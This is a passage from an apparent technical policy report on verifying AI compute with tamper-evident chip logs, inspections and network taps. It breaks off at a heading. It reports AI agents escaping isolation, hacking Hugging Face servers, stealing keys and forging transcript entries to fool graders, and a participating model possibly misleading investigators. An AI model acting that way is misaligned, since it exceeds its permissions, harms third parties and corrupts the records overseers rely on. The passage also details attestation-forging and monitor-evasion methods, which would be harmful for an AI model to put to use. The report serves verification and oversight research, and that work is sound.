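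A fraud at the Miccosukee casino in Florida shows how a memory reset can hide tampering. The Justice Department said that employees in the casino's video game department tampered with gaming machines from January 2011 to May 2015 to produce false credit vouchers, which accomplices exchanged for cash. The Miami Herald reported that, according to the indictment, the employees then used a RAM clear to delete the machines' record of the false credits, and that a prosecutor put the total at $5.3 million. All eight defendants pleaded guilty, the last two in January 2020.

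The four employees were two technicians, their supervisor and the supervisor's own boss, according to the Miami Herald. A rule requiring three signatures from that department would not have stopped them. A k-of-n rule protects the log only if the signers don't answer to each other or to the same employer. The case doesn't show whether Pennsylvania's or Maine's rules work, since neither applied there.

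### When the chip can't sign or a patch can't wait

A chip that no longer starts can't sign a final log head. Pennsylvania has a casino rule for the equivalent case. If a machine stops responding and the casino can't restore its connection to the central computer, nobody may clear the machine until a compliance representative has recorded the machine's financial meters.

An inspector may be unable to read anything from an AI chip, so the verifier would have to rely on the last head it received. The size of the gap in the records depends on how often chips send heads. Suppose 1,000 of the 5,000 repairs each year involve chips too damaged to sign. If every chip sends a head and a copy of its new entries once a day, at most 1,000 chip-days of entries are missing a year, during which the chips could perform about 9 × 10^22 operations at full speed. If chips do this once a month, the gap could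 be 30 times as large, or about a quarter of the EU's threshold.

An operator might break chips on purpose to avoid signing. With daily copies, destroying 4,000 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 million and hide at most one day's work, about 3 per cent of the threshold. A false alarm in a tamper-responsive enclosure can have the same result, because it wipes the signing key. The register should list both kinds of event as resets without a token, and an inspector should examine the chip before it gets a new log key.

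Installing an urgent security patch shouldn't count as a reset, since it doesn't need to erase the log or open a privileged mode. Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) proposes chips that need a periodic licence. Under this proposal, the manufacturer fixes a flaw, then instructs owners to update and to raise the chip's minimum firmware version. Caliptra uses the same defence against downgrades. This is quick because it takes only one signature, whereas a panel of five governments and companies would need longer to review the code.

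The operator can cause delays too. In one arrangement that Petrie and Aarne describe, each licence specifies the oldest firmware version allowed. The operator of a chip with a three-month licence could put off installing a new patch for that long. Shorter licences reduce the delay but are more work for operators.

One compromise would be to let the vendor and one approver from the verifier's side authorise an emergency patch for 30 days, after which it lapses unless the full panel confirms it. The chip shouldn't raise its minimum version until the panel confirms the patch, or a lapsed patch would leave it with no firmware it could run. An emergency patch carries more risk than any single reset because it could secretly switch off logging on many chips at once. In 30 days at 40 per cent of full speed, 100,000 chips could do about 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The witnesses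 would notice if the chips stopped sending heads, but not if the patch made them send false ones, so the approver has to read the code even in an emergency.

If a reset needs signatures from three of five approvers, the system still works after two of them lose their keys. After a third loss, nobody can authorise another reset or replace the lost keys, because replacing a key also takes three signatures. The remaining approvers should therefore replace each lost key immediately. Each approver could also sign a harmless test message every month, to check that they still have their key before it is needed.

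Backup copies of an approver's key help, but they make misuse harder to rule out. Petrie and Aarne note that a signature proves that an approver signed off on an update, but proving that the approver didn't would probably require hardware-backed evidence from every device that holds their key. An approver with four backups would need such evidence from five devices.

### Approvers who collude or refuse

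The choice of k decides which problem is worse. With five approvers:

| Signatures required | Approvers who must collude to allow a false reset | Approvers who can block a genuine one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

A three-of-five signature threshold is not balanced if the five signatories are the vendor, the foundry, the operator's government, the verifier's government and an international body, because the first three might all be on the operator's side. Requiring at least one signature from each side on every token would stop those three from approving a reset alone, but it would also give each side a veto.

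Colluding approvers can approve 4,000 false resets, but they can't keep them out of the register's count, because the chip requires proof that each reset is registered. This also makes it easier to show that an approver did not authorise a reset, because the chip won't reset on an unregistered signature. The colluders might try to show the chip a private copy of the register. To prevent this, the chip could require witnesses from both sides to have signed the register's latest head. But if all of one side's witnesses refused to sign, that side could block every reset, which would partly restore the veto.

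Petrie and colleagues say that requiring an unexpired licence for general use of a chip effectively creates a remote off-switch. For some purposes, this may be the aim. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* discusses giving each bloc of states the ability to disable much of the others' AI computing. The blocs wouldn't be expected to use this ability regularly, but states that had fallen behind could use the threat to negotiate a slowdown or a share of the technology. In a scheme that was only supposed to keep records, the same power would give the operator's government a good reason to refuse to join.

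A veto over resets is much weaker than this, because it can't stop a chip that works. In the example, a hostile approver could keep 5,000 broken chips a year out of service. Replacing them would cost $150 million a year, and if the operator couldn't buy replacements, it would lose about 14 per cent of its chips in three years. A veto over firmware updates is more dangerous, since the same approver could leave a known flaw unpatched in all 100,000 chips.

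The operator could be guaranteed a way to open the chip if the approvers didn't answer within two weeks. The chip would then lose its log key and could rejoin the register only as a new device, after an inspection. Petrie and colleagues propose a similar guarantee for licences, a "baseline ruleset" of uses that no authority can take away. They warn that it would be difficult to force owners to update such a ruleset, so any loophole in it might stay open. A guaranteed way to open a chip carries the same risk.

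Baker and colleagues offer another option for licences, in which the verifier can see requests but not veto them. A few of the operator's own chips would approve the requests, and the verifier would monitor all communication with those chips. The operator would keep backups in highly secure places in case somebody sabotaged the approving chips to cut off its licences.

This arrangement may suit resets better than licences, because the verifier mainly needs to know that a reset took place and to have the old log, and it would get both. The 4,000 false repairs would be just as conspicuous. The verifier couldn't stop a suspicious reset, but the witness would already have the chip's final log head and the sealed copy by the time the chip opened.

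## Physical attacks, inspections and measurements from outside the chip

The operator of a compute log usually owns the building and can open any server in it for as long as they like. Shavit notes that hardware security specialists generally expect someone with unlimited physical access to be able to defeat a chip's attestation and firmware checks. He therefore adds physical inspections, assuming that most such attacks damage the chip in ways an inspector would see. Several attacks published since then make that assumption look less safe.

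### Forged attestations on AMD servers

AMD's EPYC server processors contain a small separate processor that checks firmware at start-up and signs attestations for confidential virtual machines. Each AI chip depends on a host processor, which may be an EPYC. Shavit suggests that an AI chip without its own attestation could be permanently joined to a host that has it, and the host would run the logging. A forged attestation from the host could then make a false log look genuine.

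Researchers have broken into AMD's security processor with fault attacks, which briefly disturb a chip's voltage or clock so that it makes a mistake. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes earlier work in which well-timed faults bypassed the signature check at start-up, so that the processor loaded unapproved firmware. In AMD's first confidential-computing servers, each chip also had one permanent attestation key that firmware could access. An attacker could install old, flawed firmware, extract the key and use it to sign reports stating any firmware version. Updating the firmware didn't prevent this, because the key never changed.

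AMD redesigned the keys for its third EPYC generation, called Milan. Each layer of firmware has a version number v between 0 and 255, and the chip hashes a secret seed a different number of times for each version:

seed for version v = starting seed, hashed 255 − v times

Firmware version 10 gets a value hashed 245 times, and version 12 gets one hashed 243 times. Hashing version 12's value twice more gives version 10's, but getting version 12's value from version 10's would require reversing the hash. Someone who breaks old firmware therefore can't sign as newer firmware without the chip's original seed.

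In 2026, Shen and Qin extracted that seed from Milan processors using only software. They broke into old firmware through a flaw that AMD had briefly acknowledged in 2021, and found that AMD had protected critical fuses against reading but not properly against writing. With the seed, they could forge a valid attestation for any firmware version. The attack requires full control of the server and the ability to change its stored firmware, both of which an operator already has. Shen and Qin reported the two flaws to AMD in January and April, and AMD issued a security brief on the first.

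The attacker doesn't have to open the server, so a seal on the case would stay intact. One of the two ways to extract the seed permanently changes the chip's fuses, which an inspector might be able to detect. The attack has been shown only on Milan, but a verifier who accepted Milan processors as hosts would need evidence other than their attestations.

### Reading secrets between the processor and its memory

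Three attacks published in 2025, TEE.fail, WireTap and Battering RAM, targeted the connection between a server's processor and its main memory. A trusted execution environment (TEE), the protected area that confidential computing relies on, encrypts data before sending it to memory, so anyone who intercepts the data should see it only in scrambled form. The attacker fits a device called an interposer between a memory module and its slot.

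*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces TEE.fail and Battering RAM to the same weakness. As long as the encryption key stays the same, the same data at the same address always encrypts to the same ciphertext. In TEE.fail, the attacker observes these repetitions and infers secrets from them. In Battering RAM, the attacker makes several addresses point to the same memory location and uses the overlap to extract secrets. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) describes WireTap as using an interposer to break the server version of SGX, an Intel TEE.

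TEE.fail is the most worrying of the three for a compute log. According to The Hacker News (2025), its interposer uses off-the-shelf equipment costing less than $1,000. It works on servers with DDR5 memory, while WireTap and Battering RAM attacked the older DDR4. The researchers extracted keys from Intel's and AMD's TEEs, including attestation keys from fully updated machines that still counted as trusted. They used stolen keys to defeat Nvidia's confidential computing, so that AI jobs could run without protection while the attestation still passed.

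The stolen keys came from the host processors, not the Nvidia chips. An H100's memory is in the same package as the chip, with no slot for an interposer, so attacking it this way would presumably be much harder.

SecurityWeek reported that Intel and AMD both published advisories, but SC Media reported that neither company planned a fix. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) explains that physical attacks are out of scope for AMD's technology. Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* describes TEEs as meant to protect users who send their data to servers they don't control. AMD's position is reasonable for a customer who trusts the cloud provider to guard its building, but it is of little use to a verifier, who suspects the party guarding the building.

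Encrypting data differently at each write helps resist this kind of attack. Intel's consumer version of SGX did this, but it has been discontinued, partly for performance reasons. *TEE Anchor* concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix isn't realistic as of 2026, because a fix would require changing the encryption circuits inside the processor.

The operator could also remove the interposer before an inspection. An inspector who examined only the chips might then find nothing wrong.

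### What a stolen key is worth

With a stolen attestation key, the operator can answer fresh challenges from any computer and report that approved firmware is running when it isn't. If the same key signs the log, or certifies the key that does, the operator can also invent entries.

A stolen key doesn't let the operator change entries covered by heads that a witness already holds, or sign for a different chip. It also doesn't change the log stored in the real chip. An inspector can compare that log with the heads that witnesses received, and the two won't match unless the operator has also put the false log into the chip's protected storage. The verifier can revoke the key once it learns of the theft.

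A single key is of very little use to an operator hiding a large training run. In the example of 10,000 H100s, a run at the EU's threshold would occupy about 3,200 chips for all ninety days. The operator would need about 3,200 keys if each chip signs its own log, or about 400 if one host signs for eight AI chips, a common number in a server.

Even with a new $1,000 interposer for each one, equipping 400 servers would cost $400,000, about the price of 13 H100s, so money isn't much of an obstacle. Opening 400 of the cluster's 1,250 servers without anyone noticing would be harder.

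### Seals, enclosures and cameras

A seal on an AI chip's package wouldn't reveal an interposer in the host's memory slots. The seal would have to cover the slots or the whole server to reveal one. Engineers would then break it whenever they replaced a faulty memory module, so each repair would need a record and a new seal.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* points out that attackers, such as the operator, can secretly test their methods on copies of the equipment and use them on the real system only once they work reliably. It describes seals as useful but unlikely to give full assurance against a highly capable adversary in the near future, if ever. It therefore assumes that cameras, sensors or vetted guards monitor the equipment continuously, while inspectors check seals and other components at random.

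Cameras can show who opened a server and when, but their recordings need much the same protection as the chip's log. If the operator controls the only copy, it can delete an hour of footage or replace it with footage from an earlier hour. The operator also has good reason to object to a foreign government watching its engineers. *A system overview* suggests that sensors listening for suspicious radio or sound signals send the verifier only an alarm. Camera footage could similarly stay sealed until both sides agreed to open it.

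A tamper-responsive enclosure like the one Petrie and colleagues propose would have to surround the host and its memory as well as the AI chip to protect against an interposer. It would also need openings for power, cooling and network cables, and each opening would be a possible way in. Baker and colleagues list tamper-proof server enclosures among the equipment that still has to be designed and manufactured.

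Petrie has proposed another defence for chips that need a licence to run. Each chip would contain thousands of redundant security blocks, and each block would check the licence independently. Suppose a chip has 5,000 blocks and an attacker with laboratory equipment can disable one an hour. Disabling every block on that one chip would take nearly seven months of continuous work. The blocks protect much less well against a flaw they all share, because an attack that works on one probably works on the rest.

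This idea suits licences better than logs. A block that checks licences needs only a public key, which is useless to a thief, while a block that signs log entries has to hold a secret key. If all the blocks hold the same secret key, a thief who extracts it from one can forge the signatures of all of them. Each block would therefore need its own key, and the verifier would have to require signatures from nearly all of them. At 64 bytes each, 5,000 signatures come to 320 KB per log head, which would be too much for every entry but manageable once a day.

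### How many chips to inspect

Under Shavit's scheme, an inspector confirms that the chip has the serial number the verifier asked for, compares the hashes of its weight snapshots with the operator's reports, and checks whether anyone has tampered with the logging mechanism. The inspection can take place in the data centre or at a neutral site. If it takes place at a neutral site, the operator can first remove sensitive parts such as storage.

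The verifier doesn't have to inspect every chip, because finding one that took part in the hidden run is enough. Shavit calculates the number of inspections needed in each period as:

s ≥ [ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − q)] × (T_m ÷ T)

where

q = [H ÷ (a × T × C)] × (1 − e^(−f × T_m))

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| s | Chips to inspect in each inspection period |
| p | Desired probability of catching the run |
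| q | Probability that one randomly chosen chip took part and holds a snapshot from the run |
| H | Operations in the run |
| a | Operations one chip can do per day |
| T | Length of the run in days |
| C | Chips the operator owns |
| f | Average snapshots per chip per day |
| T_m | Length of an inspection period in days |

The first part of q is the share of the operator's chips that the run needs, and the second is the probability that a chip has taken at least one snapshot during the period. One inspection misses the run with probability 1 − q, so n inspections all miss it with probability (1 − q)^n. The verifier chooses n so that this probability is at most 1 − p, and spreads the inspections over the length of the run.

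In one example, an operator with 100,000 H100s carries out a run of 1.27 × 10^26 operations over 365 days. The inspection period is 30 days, each chip takes 0.1 snapshots a day, and the verifier wants 90 per cent confidence.

1. One chip does 8.64 × 10^19 operations a day, so the run takes about 1.47 million chip-days. Over 365 days, that is 4,027 chips, or 4.03 per cent of the total.

2. The probability that a chip has a snapshot after 30 days is 1 − e^(−3), or about 95 per cent.

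3. Multiplying the two gives q = 0.0383. Each inspection has slightly less than a 4 per cent chance of catching the run.

4. ln(0.1) ÷ ln(0.9617) is about 59, so the verifier needs 59 inspections over the year.

5. Multiplying by 30 ÷ 365 gives 4.85 inspections per period, or five in practice.

Shavit's own table gives 60 a year. Its caption gives T as 30 days, but the figures match a year-long run. H covers only the part of the run after the model crosses the legal threshold.

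Smaller runs are much harder to find. Catching a run of 9.9 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU's threshold, would take 771 inspections a year of the same operator. An operator with fewer chips needs a larger share of them for the same run. In the example of 10,000 H100s, six inspections a month over the ninety days would give a 90 per cent chance of catching a run of 10^25 operations. These figures assume that training uses every chip at full speed. In practice the operator would need more chips, which makes the run easier to catch.

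An operator might try to avoid detection by using fewer chips for longer, but the verifier then has more time to find them. In the worked case, with snapshots frequent enough that every chip has one, stretching the run indefinitely would lower the chance of detection only from 90 to about 89.5 per cent. Using more chips for less time doesn't help either, because the total number of snapshots stays the same, spread over more chips. Several companies could each contribute a few chips to a shared run. Shavit proposes treating all their chips as one stock, although this takes many more inspections.

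The formula also assumes that the snapshots survive or that an inspector can see that someone has interfered with the chip. Suppose the operator can wipe 90 per cent of the 4,027 chips without leaving a trace. Only a tenth of them can then give the run away, so q falls from 0.0383 to 0.00383, and ln(0.1) ÷ ln(0.99617) is about 601. The number of inspections rises about tenfold:

| Share of the run's chips wiped without trace | Inspections needed per year |
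|---|---|
| None | 59 |
| 50% | 119 |
| 90% | 601 |
| 99% | 6,016 |
| 100% | No number is enough |

Even 601 inspections a year would be manageable for one operator, as Shavit expects a single inspector to check at least 1,000 chips a year. Worldwide monitoring would be harder. He estimates that catching a run of about 10^25 operations among ten million more powerful chips would take 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. If operators could wipe 90 per cent of the evidence, it would take about 2,300. Better seals could therefore help more than any realistic increase in staff.

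Advance notice would make cheating far easier. Of the 59 chips inspected in the worked case, only two or three would normally have taken part in the run. An operator who knew the selection a week ahead could wipe those few and leave the other 4,000 alone. The verifier should therefore announce each choice only when an inspector is ready to take control of the chip.

### Watching the cables instead

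In April 2026, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published a proposal by Cankaya and colleagues to hash all traffic in and out of a data centre. This approach does not rely on the AI chip. Its main component is a passive optical splitter, which can be as simple as two glass fibres fused together so that some of the light goes each way. The splitter has no electronics that could hide a backdoor, and an inspector can check the glass with a microscope.

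A gateway with these splitters would handle all traffic between the cluster and the outside world:

1. The gateway overwrites parts of each data packet that could hide a message, such as the number that marks the start of a connection.

2. Where the new value has to be random, each side contributes a number. Both first send a hash of their number, then reveal it, and the gateway combines the two. For example, 0110 and 1010 give 1100, with a 1 wherever the two differ. Neither side can choose the result.

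3. The gateway briefly holds the packets and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that their timing can't carry a message.

4. A processor that the verifier trusts hashes the contents of the packets and sends out only the hashes.

5. A splitter gives the operator a copy of everything sent to the verifier. The operator can recompute the hashes and confirm that nothing else is leaving.

6. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes, and the operator has to supply the matching data to a secure facility that repeats the computation.

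Hashing data doesn't always keep it secret. AI models produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and a model might have a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens. If each hash covered one token in a predictable format, the verifier could hash all 200,000 possibilities and see which one matched. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a single specialised chip could guess a meaningful sequence of fewer than seven tokens within a month, so they recommend hashing at least ten tokens together.

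The operator has to keep the original data to respond to these checks. For a cluster of 100,000 chips, the worst-case estimate is 1,260 petabytes a year, which would need about €22.5 million of hard drives. This is less than 1 per cent of the cost of such a data centre, and sending the answers more efficiently would reduce it a lot.

Cankaya also wrote *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper hosted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, so the two proposals are closely related and shouldn't count as independent support for each other. The working paper puts the checking facility inside the operator's own data centre. Each side installs a computer that it trusts, both computers examine the same data, and no result leaves the facility unless the two computers agree.

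The working paper argues that researchers should give low priority to building a chip that two rival states can both trust. It says nuclear arms control researchers tried for three decades to build mutually trusted electronics and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. It also cites a demonstration of a hardware backdoor that is nearly impossible to detect, even with an electron microscope. The backdoor was made by changing the chemical treatment of the silicon, without adding circuits.

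### Chip logs and cable taps compared

Both designs record hashes and let the operator keep the underlying data. They differ in where they measure.

| | Log inside the chip | Taps on outside cables |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Direct access to code and data | Only what enters or leaves |
| Retrofitting | Insecure chips may need replacing | Possible with existing chips |
| Confidentiality | Hard to rule out hidden collection | Operator can check everything sent out |
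| Undeclared sites | Missed without a complete chip register | Missed without a complete chip register |

Baker and colleagues say on-chip mechanisms give the greatest visibility into how a chip is used. Cankaya would reply that this visibility is worth little if the verifier can't trust the chip, and the attacks on AMD and Intel processors support him. He can also argue that a hidden run has limited value if its results can't leave the building.

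An operator may be able to smuggle results out inside ordinary answers. Rounding differences between chips can slightly change a model's output, so the repeated computation has to tolerate small deviations, and an operator can use that tolerance to hide data. Cankaya and colleagues estimate the leak at about 0.1 bits per token. In the worst case, with every chip busy serving users, 200,000 chips each producing 2,000 tokens a second would leak 40 million bits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. They hope to prevent this by making the computation exactly repeatable, and point to software released by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek that reportedly does so with little loss of speed.

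Some valuable results are also very small. A hidden run might produce a chemical formula or a single strategic recommendation, which would fit through almost any gap. Cankaya and colleagues therefore recommend further checks inside the cluster. Taps between the chips would capture more, but according to the working paper, this internal traffic is much heavier, more sensitive to delays, and hard to interpret on its own.

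The clearest advantage of the taps is that they can be retrofitted. The working paper sets a target of installation within weeks or months, for less than 10 per cent of the cost of the monitored hardware and ideally less than 1 per cent. A new generation of secure chips would take years. But the full gateway is still untested. A simulation by Cankaya and colleagues handled 39 million bits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion. They argue that existing network equipment already performs the individual tasks at such speeds, and expect that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months.

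A supporter of chip logs could reply that the retrofit requires more than a gateway, because it also has to block other ways for data to leave the building, including radio signals, power lines and people carrying storage devices. Updating the firmware on chips that already have secure boot might be quicker, if the verifier trusts the vendor.

The taps let the operator see exactly what the verifier receives, whereas a state that buys foreign chips can't easily rule out hidden data collection. But the operator must keep a record of its customers' traffic for as long as the agreement requires, and many customers would object. Weight snapshots don't require the operator to store customers' conversations, though the training transcripts that go with them are sensitive too.

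Neither method can find a data centre that the verifier doesn't know about. A log that travels with the chip doesn't solve this, because a chip missing from the register can run at a hidden site without anyone asking for its log. Besides tracking chips through the supply chain, the verifier could use whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies, as Baker and colleagues suggest. These don't depend on any equipment at the site.

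Baker and colleagues recommend combining several independent methods, and the example of the stolen keys shows why. Suppose the operator uses the keys to claim that 3,200 chips spent ninety days serving users when they were training a model. At 2,000 tokens per second each, the chips would have produced 6.4 million tokens per second. That is about 1.3 gigabytes of outgoing traffic per second at the 200 bytes per token that Cankaya and colleagues assume. If the cable taps recorded far less, the operator could say that demand was low and the chips were mostly idle. But an H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 3,200 chips training at full power could use around 2 megawatts, and a power meter outside the operator's control would show that they weren't idle.

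## What device logs can and cannot prove about a safety incident

A compute log is meant to show how much work an operator's chips did and, ideally, on which model. After a safety incident, investigators also want to know what an AI system did, who told it to, and who knew, but much of that information never reaches the AI chip.

An AI agent is a model that acts through software tools, for example by running a command or opening a web page. The chip computes the agent's output as a series of numbers, each standing for a word or part of a word. A program on the host processor turns the numbers into text, checks it for a request to run a command, runs any command requested and passes the result back to the model. The chip does the same kind of arithmetic whether the output is a command to delete a hospital's database or a recipe.

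| Source of the record | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| AI chip | Hash of the model's weights, kernels, amount of work, firmware and mode | What happened to the output |
| Host processor | Programs started, files changed, commands run | What happened on other machines |
| Network card | Time, size and destination of each connection | Contents, if encrypted |
| Software that runs the agent | Instructions, the model's written reasoning, tool calls and replies | Whether a tool did what it reported |
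| Outside service | Requests that arrived | Which model sent them |

An incident record has to join several signed logs. To link their entries, the agent software could number each request, and every device could include that number in its log. Matching entries by time isn't enough, because a chip may work on many requests at once and a large model runs on several chips.

Suppose request 58,211 leads to a break-in. The chip's log identifies the weights, the agent software's log records the command the model generated, and the host's log records the command that ran. If the two commands differ, something between the model and the host changed the command, or one of the logs is false. Investigators need all three logs to find this out, and an attacker may only have to corrupt the least secure one.

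### Sealed until something goes wrong

Such a record would contain far more of the operator's secrets than a count of operations would. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests treating detailed logs like an aircraft's "black box". The operator would store them locally and export them only if someone needed to check them after an incident. Alternatively, regulators could get access after a set delay, when the developer's secrets would be less valuable.

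Petrie and Aarne give only a few sentences to the idea of a black box, a sealed log that is opened after an incident. For this to work, the devices would have to send log heads to a witness as they record, or the operator could replace the sealed log without being detected. The parties would also need to agree in advance on what counts as an incident and who can open the log. A black box doesn't raise an alarm, so somebody has to notice the incident by other means.

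Petrie and Aarne suggest running improved detection software over old logs, so an operator who evades today's software can't be sure of evading later versions.

### What the hash of a transcript proves

An operator can make a simpler commitment with ordinary software. Suppose one of its agents finishes a job at 14:00 on 3 March. The operator takes the transcript, which lists what the agent read, wrote and did, puts a random 32-byte number r in front of it, and computes

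c = H(r || transcript)

The operator sends c to the regulator, who records when it arrived. Because r is secret, the regulator can't guess a short transcript and test the guess against c. In September, a bank complains that the agent broke into its systems that day. The operator discloses r and the transcript, and the regulator recomputes c and finds that it matches.

The regulator now knows that this exact text existed by 14:00 on 3 March and that nobody has changed it since. The operator can't have invented it in response to the complaint.

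But there may be other transcripts. The agent could have done ten jobs that day while the operator sent hashes for only nine. The operator could also have written two versions of the same transcript, one without the break-in, sent hashes of both, and waited to see which it needed. To prevent this, the operator could register each job before it starts and submit only one final hash per job. A chip log would help reveal missing transcripts. If the chips generated 50 million tokens that day and the transcripts contain 45 million, a tenth of the output is missing.

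The transcript could also have been false when the operator hashed it. Sending a hash every minute instead of once at the end would leave less time for editing, but wouldn't help if the software recorded the wrong thing. To detect that error, the regulator needs another device's record of the same event.

Even a complete and accurate transcript may not explain the cause of an incident. It records the agent's actions and written reasoning, but not how training produced a model that behaves this way.

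### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were working on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability with some apparently impossible tasks. OpenAI had meant to keep them off the internet and isolated from each other. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents got around both restrictions through Artifactory, a service that supplied their software packages. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers.

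*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. OpenAI didn't pay for the investigation, but it chose the dates in scope and could redact non-public information. The investigators had to ask OpenAI for data rather than collect it themselves.

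The investigators received 1.2 million entries from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct those. Most transcripts were also missing a small amount of activity, partly because the agents' working environments had restarted.

To estimate how much was missing, the investigators picked 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the board's activity, and that the transcripts captured slightly more than 90 per cent of it. This is a good test of completeness because it compares two separate records, though OpenAI supplied both.

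At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7 per cent, also recorded tool calls that didn't match what had happened. The agents wrongly believed that an automated grader would read their transcripts to check for cheating, and at least 20 per cent of the agents in the dataset expressed clear interest in tampering. Wijk and colleagues found cases that were small, obvious tests, but couldn't rule out subtler ones. The steps that set up a false entry were still visible in the transcript.

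So far, the operator has been the one with a motive to falsify a log. Here the AI agents had that motive, and OpenAI needed an accurate record to find out what they had done. An operator might therefore want tamper-evident logs even if no regulator asks for them.

OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that reach its graders and monitors. Wijk and colleagues say the agents altered outputs in the transcripts they reviewed. Both could be true if the graders and monitors relied on a record other than those transcripts. A signed log of the commands that ran, kept where the agents couldn't access it, would have allowed a direct comparison.

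### Keeping the log out of the agents' reach

That would have been difficult, because the agents had broad access. On 9 July, two of them gained full control of the virtual machines that contained their test environments. By 13 July, agents had stolen the key that Artifactory used to sign administrators' credentials. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found key material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to make themselves administrators again.

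Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents could also read 956 stored secrets, including sensor credentials from OpenAI's cybersecurity monitoring tool. An intruder with those credentials might be able to send false readings to the tool, depending on how it works.

A key that never leaves a security chip would have been harder to steal, but an intruder who controls the host may still be able to make the chip sign false entries. Entries made before the break-in are safer if a witness outside the network already had the log head.

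The agents had a similar problem with their own messages. After one of them accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their posts. At least 19 agents published keys, and they sent 429 signed messages by the end of 13 July. But nobody had vouched for the keys, so a valid signature showed only that the message came from whoever had first claimed that name. At least one agent seems to have trusted a signature without checking it.

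### Which disputes a hardware log could have settled

| Question | Evidence in the two reports | Would a hardware log have settled it? |
|---|---|---|
| Which models took part? | About 95% of the agents ran an internal research model and 5% ran GPT-5.6 Sol; other models possible | Yes, if the chips had logged weight hashes and request numbers |
| Did OpenAI redact the transcripts? | OpenAI said no; the investigators saw no sign of it | Mostly, if a witness had received hashes at the time |
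| Did the recorded commands really run? | About 7% of transcripts contained false tool calls | Only with a host log that the agents couldn't alter |
| When did each step happen? | Partly reconstructed times | Yes, to within the interval between witnessed log heads |
| What did staff know beforehand? | OpenAI's account of its alerts and decisions | No |
| Why did the agents do it? | Written reasoning and a review of past training | No |

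Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* relays Hugging Face's timeline, in which the agents ran the first recovered root-level command (one with full control of the system) on an outside sandbox at 04:01 UTC on 9 July. OpenAI's timeline puts the first confirmed root access to an outside sandbox at 11:34. If both timelines refer to the same sandbox, they differ by seven and a half hours. Signed log entries from the sandbox's host, with heads sent to a witness every few minutes, could have resolved the discrepancy.

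On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's service. This was the most important link in the investigation, and it didn't depend on special hardware. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials after its own investigation, which had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same outside account. According to Dubach, Hugging Face had recovered 17,613 of the attackers' actions. The victim's records are valuable here because the operator can't edit them.

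Hardware logs would have done little to show what OpenAI knew. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run. The on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop the run, which was an inadequate response. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. A tamper-evident record of alerts could prove when each one arrived and who opened it, but not what that person understood.

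The cause predates any log from July. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. It also found that training had sometimes rewarded models for exploiting their environment. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. Wijk and colleagues' investigation didn't cover either question. If operators kept training transcripts and checkpoints, as Shavit wants, investigators could test when the behaviour first appeared.

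Better signatures on transcripts also can't ensure that whoever analyzes them does so accurately and honestly. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of AI analysis, all of it by GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. The model made errors that the investigators missed for some time, and they couldn't rule out that it had deliberately misled them.

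### Tying an agent's actions to hardware

Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, combines an agent's signed record of its actions with an attestation of the machine the agent ran on. He compares the record to a logbook that an aircraft's crew write themselves, and the attestation to a flight recorder that the manufacturer has sealed.

The method uses a TPM, the standard security chip described earlier, which holds measurements of the software that started and, in this design, of the model. When the agent completes an action, the system hashes the outcome with a fresh random number from the verifier. The TPM then signs this hash along with its measurements, which ties the outcome to the state of the machine.

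Sokolov tried four cases:

| Case | Result |
|---|---|
| Correct measurements and a fresh random number | Accepted |
| A different model measurement | Valid signature, but the mismatch showed |
| An old attestation in answer to a new challenge | Rejected as out of date |
| A forged outcome with a genuine attestation | Rejected |

These results show that the parts work together, but not how well real hardware would resist an attack, because Sokolov simulated the TPM in software on one workstation. The record was synthetic, the verifier did only some of the checks that a full one would, and a placeholder hash was used instead of a real model's measurement. Sokolov acknowledges these limits and names a test on real hardware as the next step.

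The design would probably have detected an operator secretly swapping one model for another. It might not have detected the false tool calls at OpenAI, because the agents changed part of the system after it had started. If the TPM measured only the start-up software and the model, its attestation would still have looked correct. Sokolov also points out that if a model's output is partly random, nobody can confirm it just by rerunning the model.

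### Checking a record without reading it

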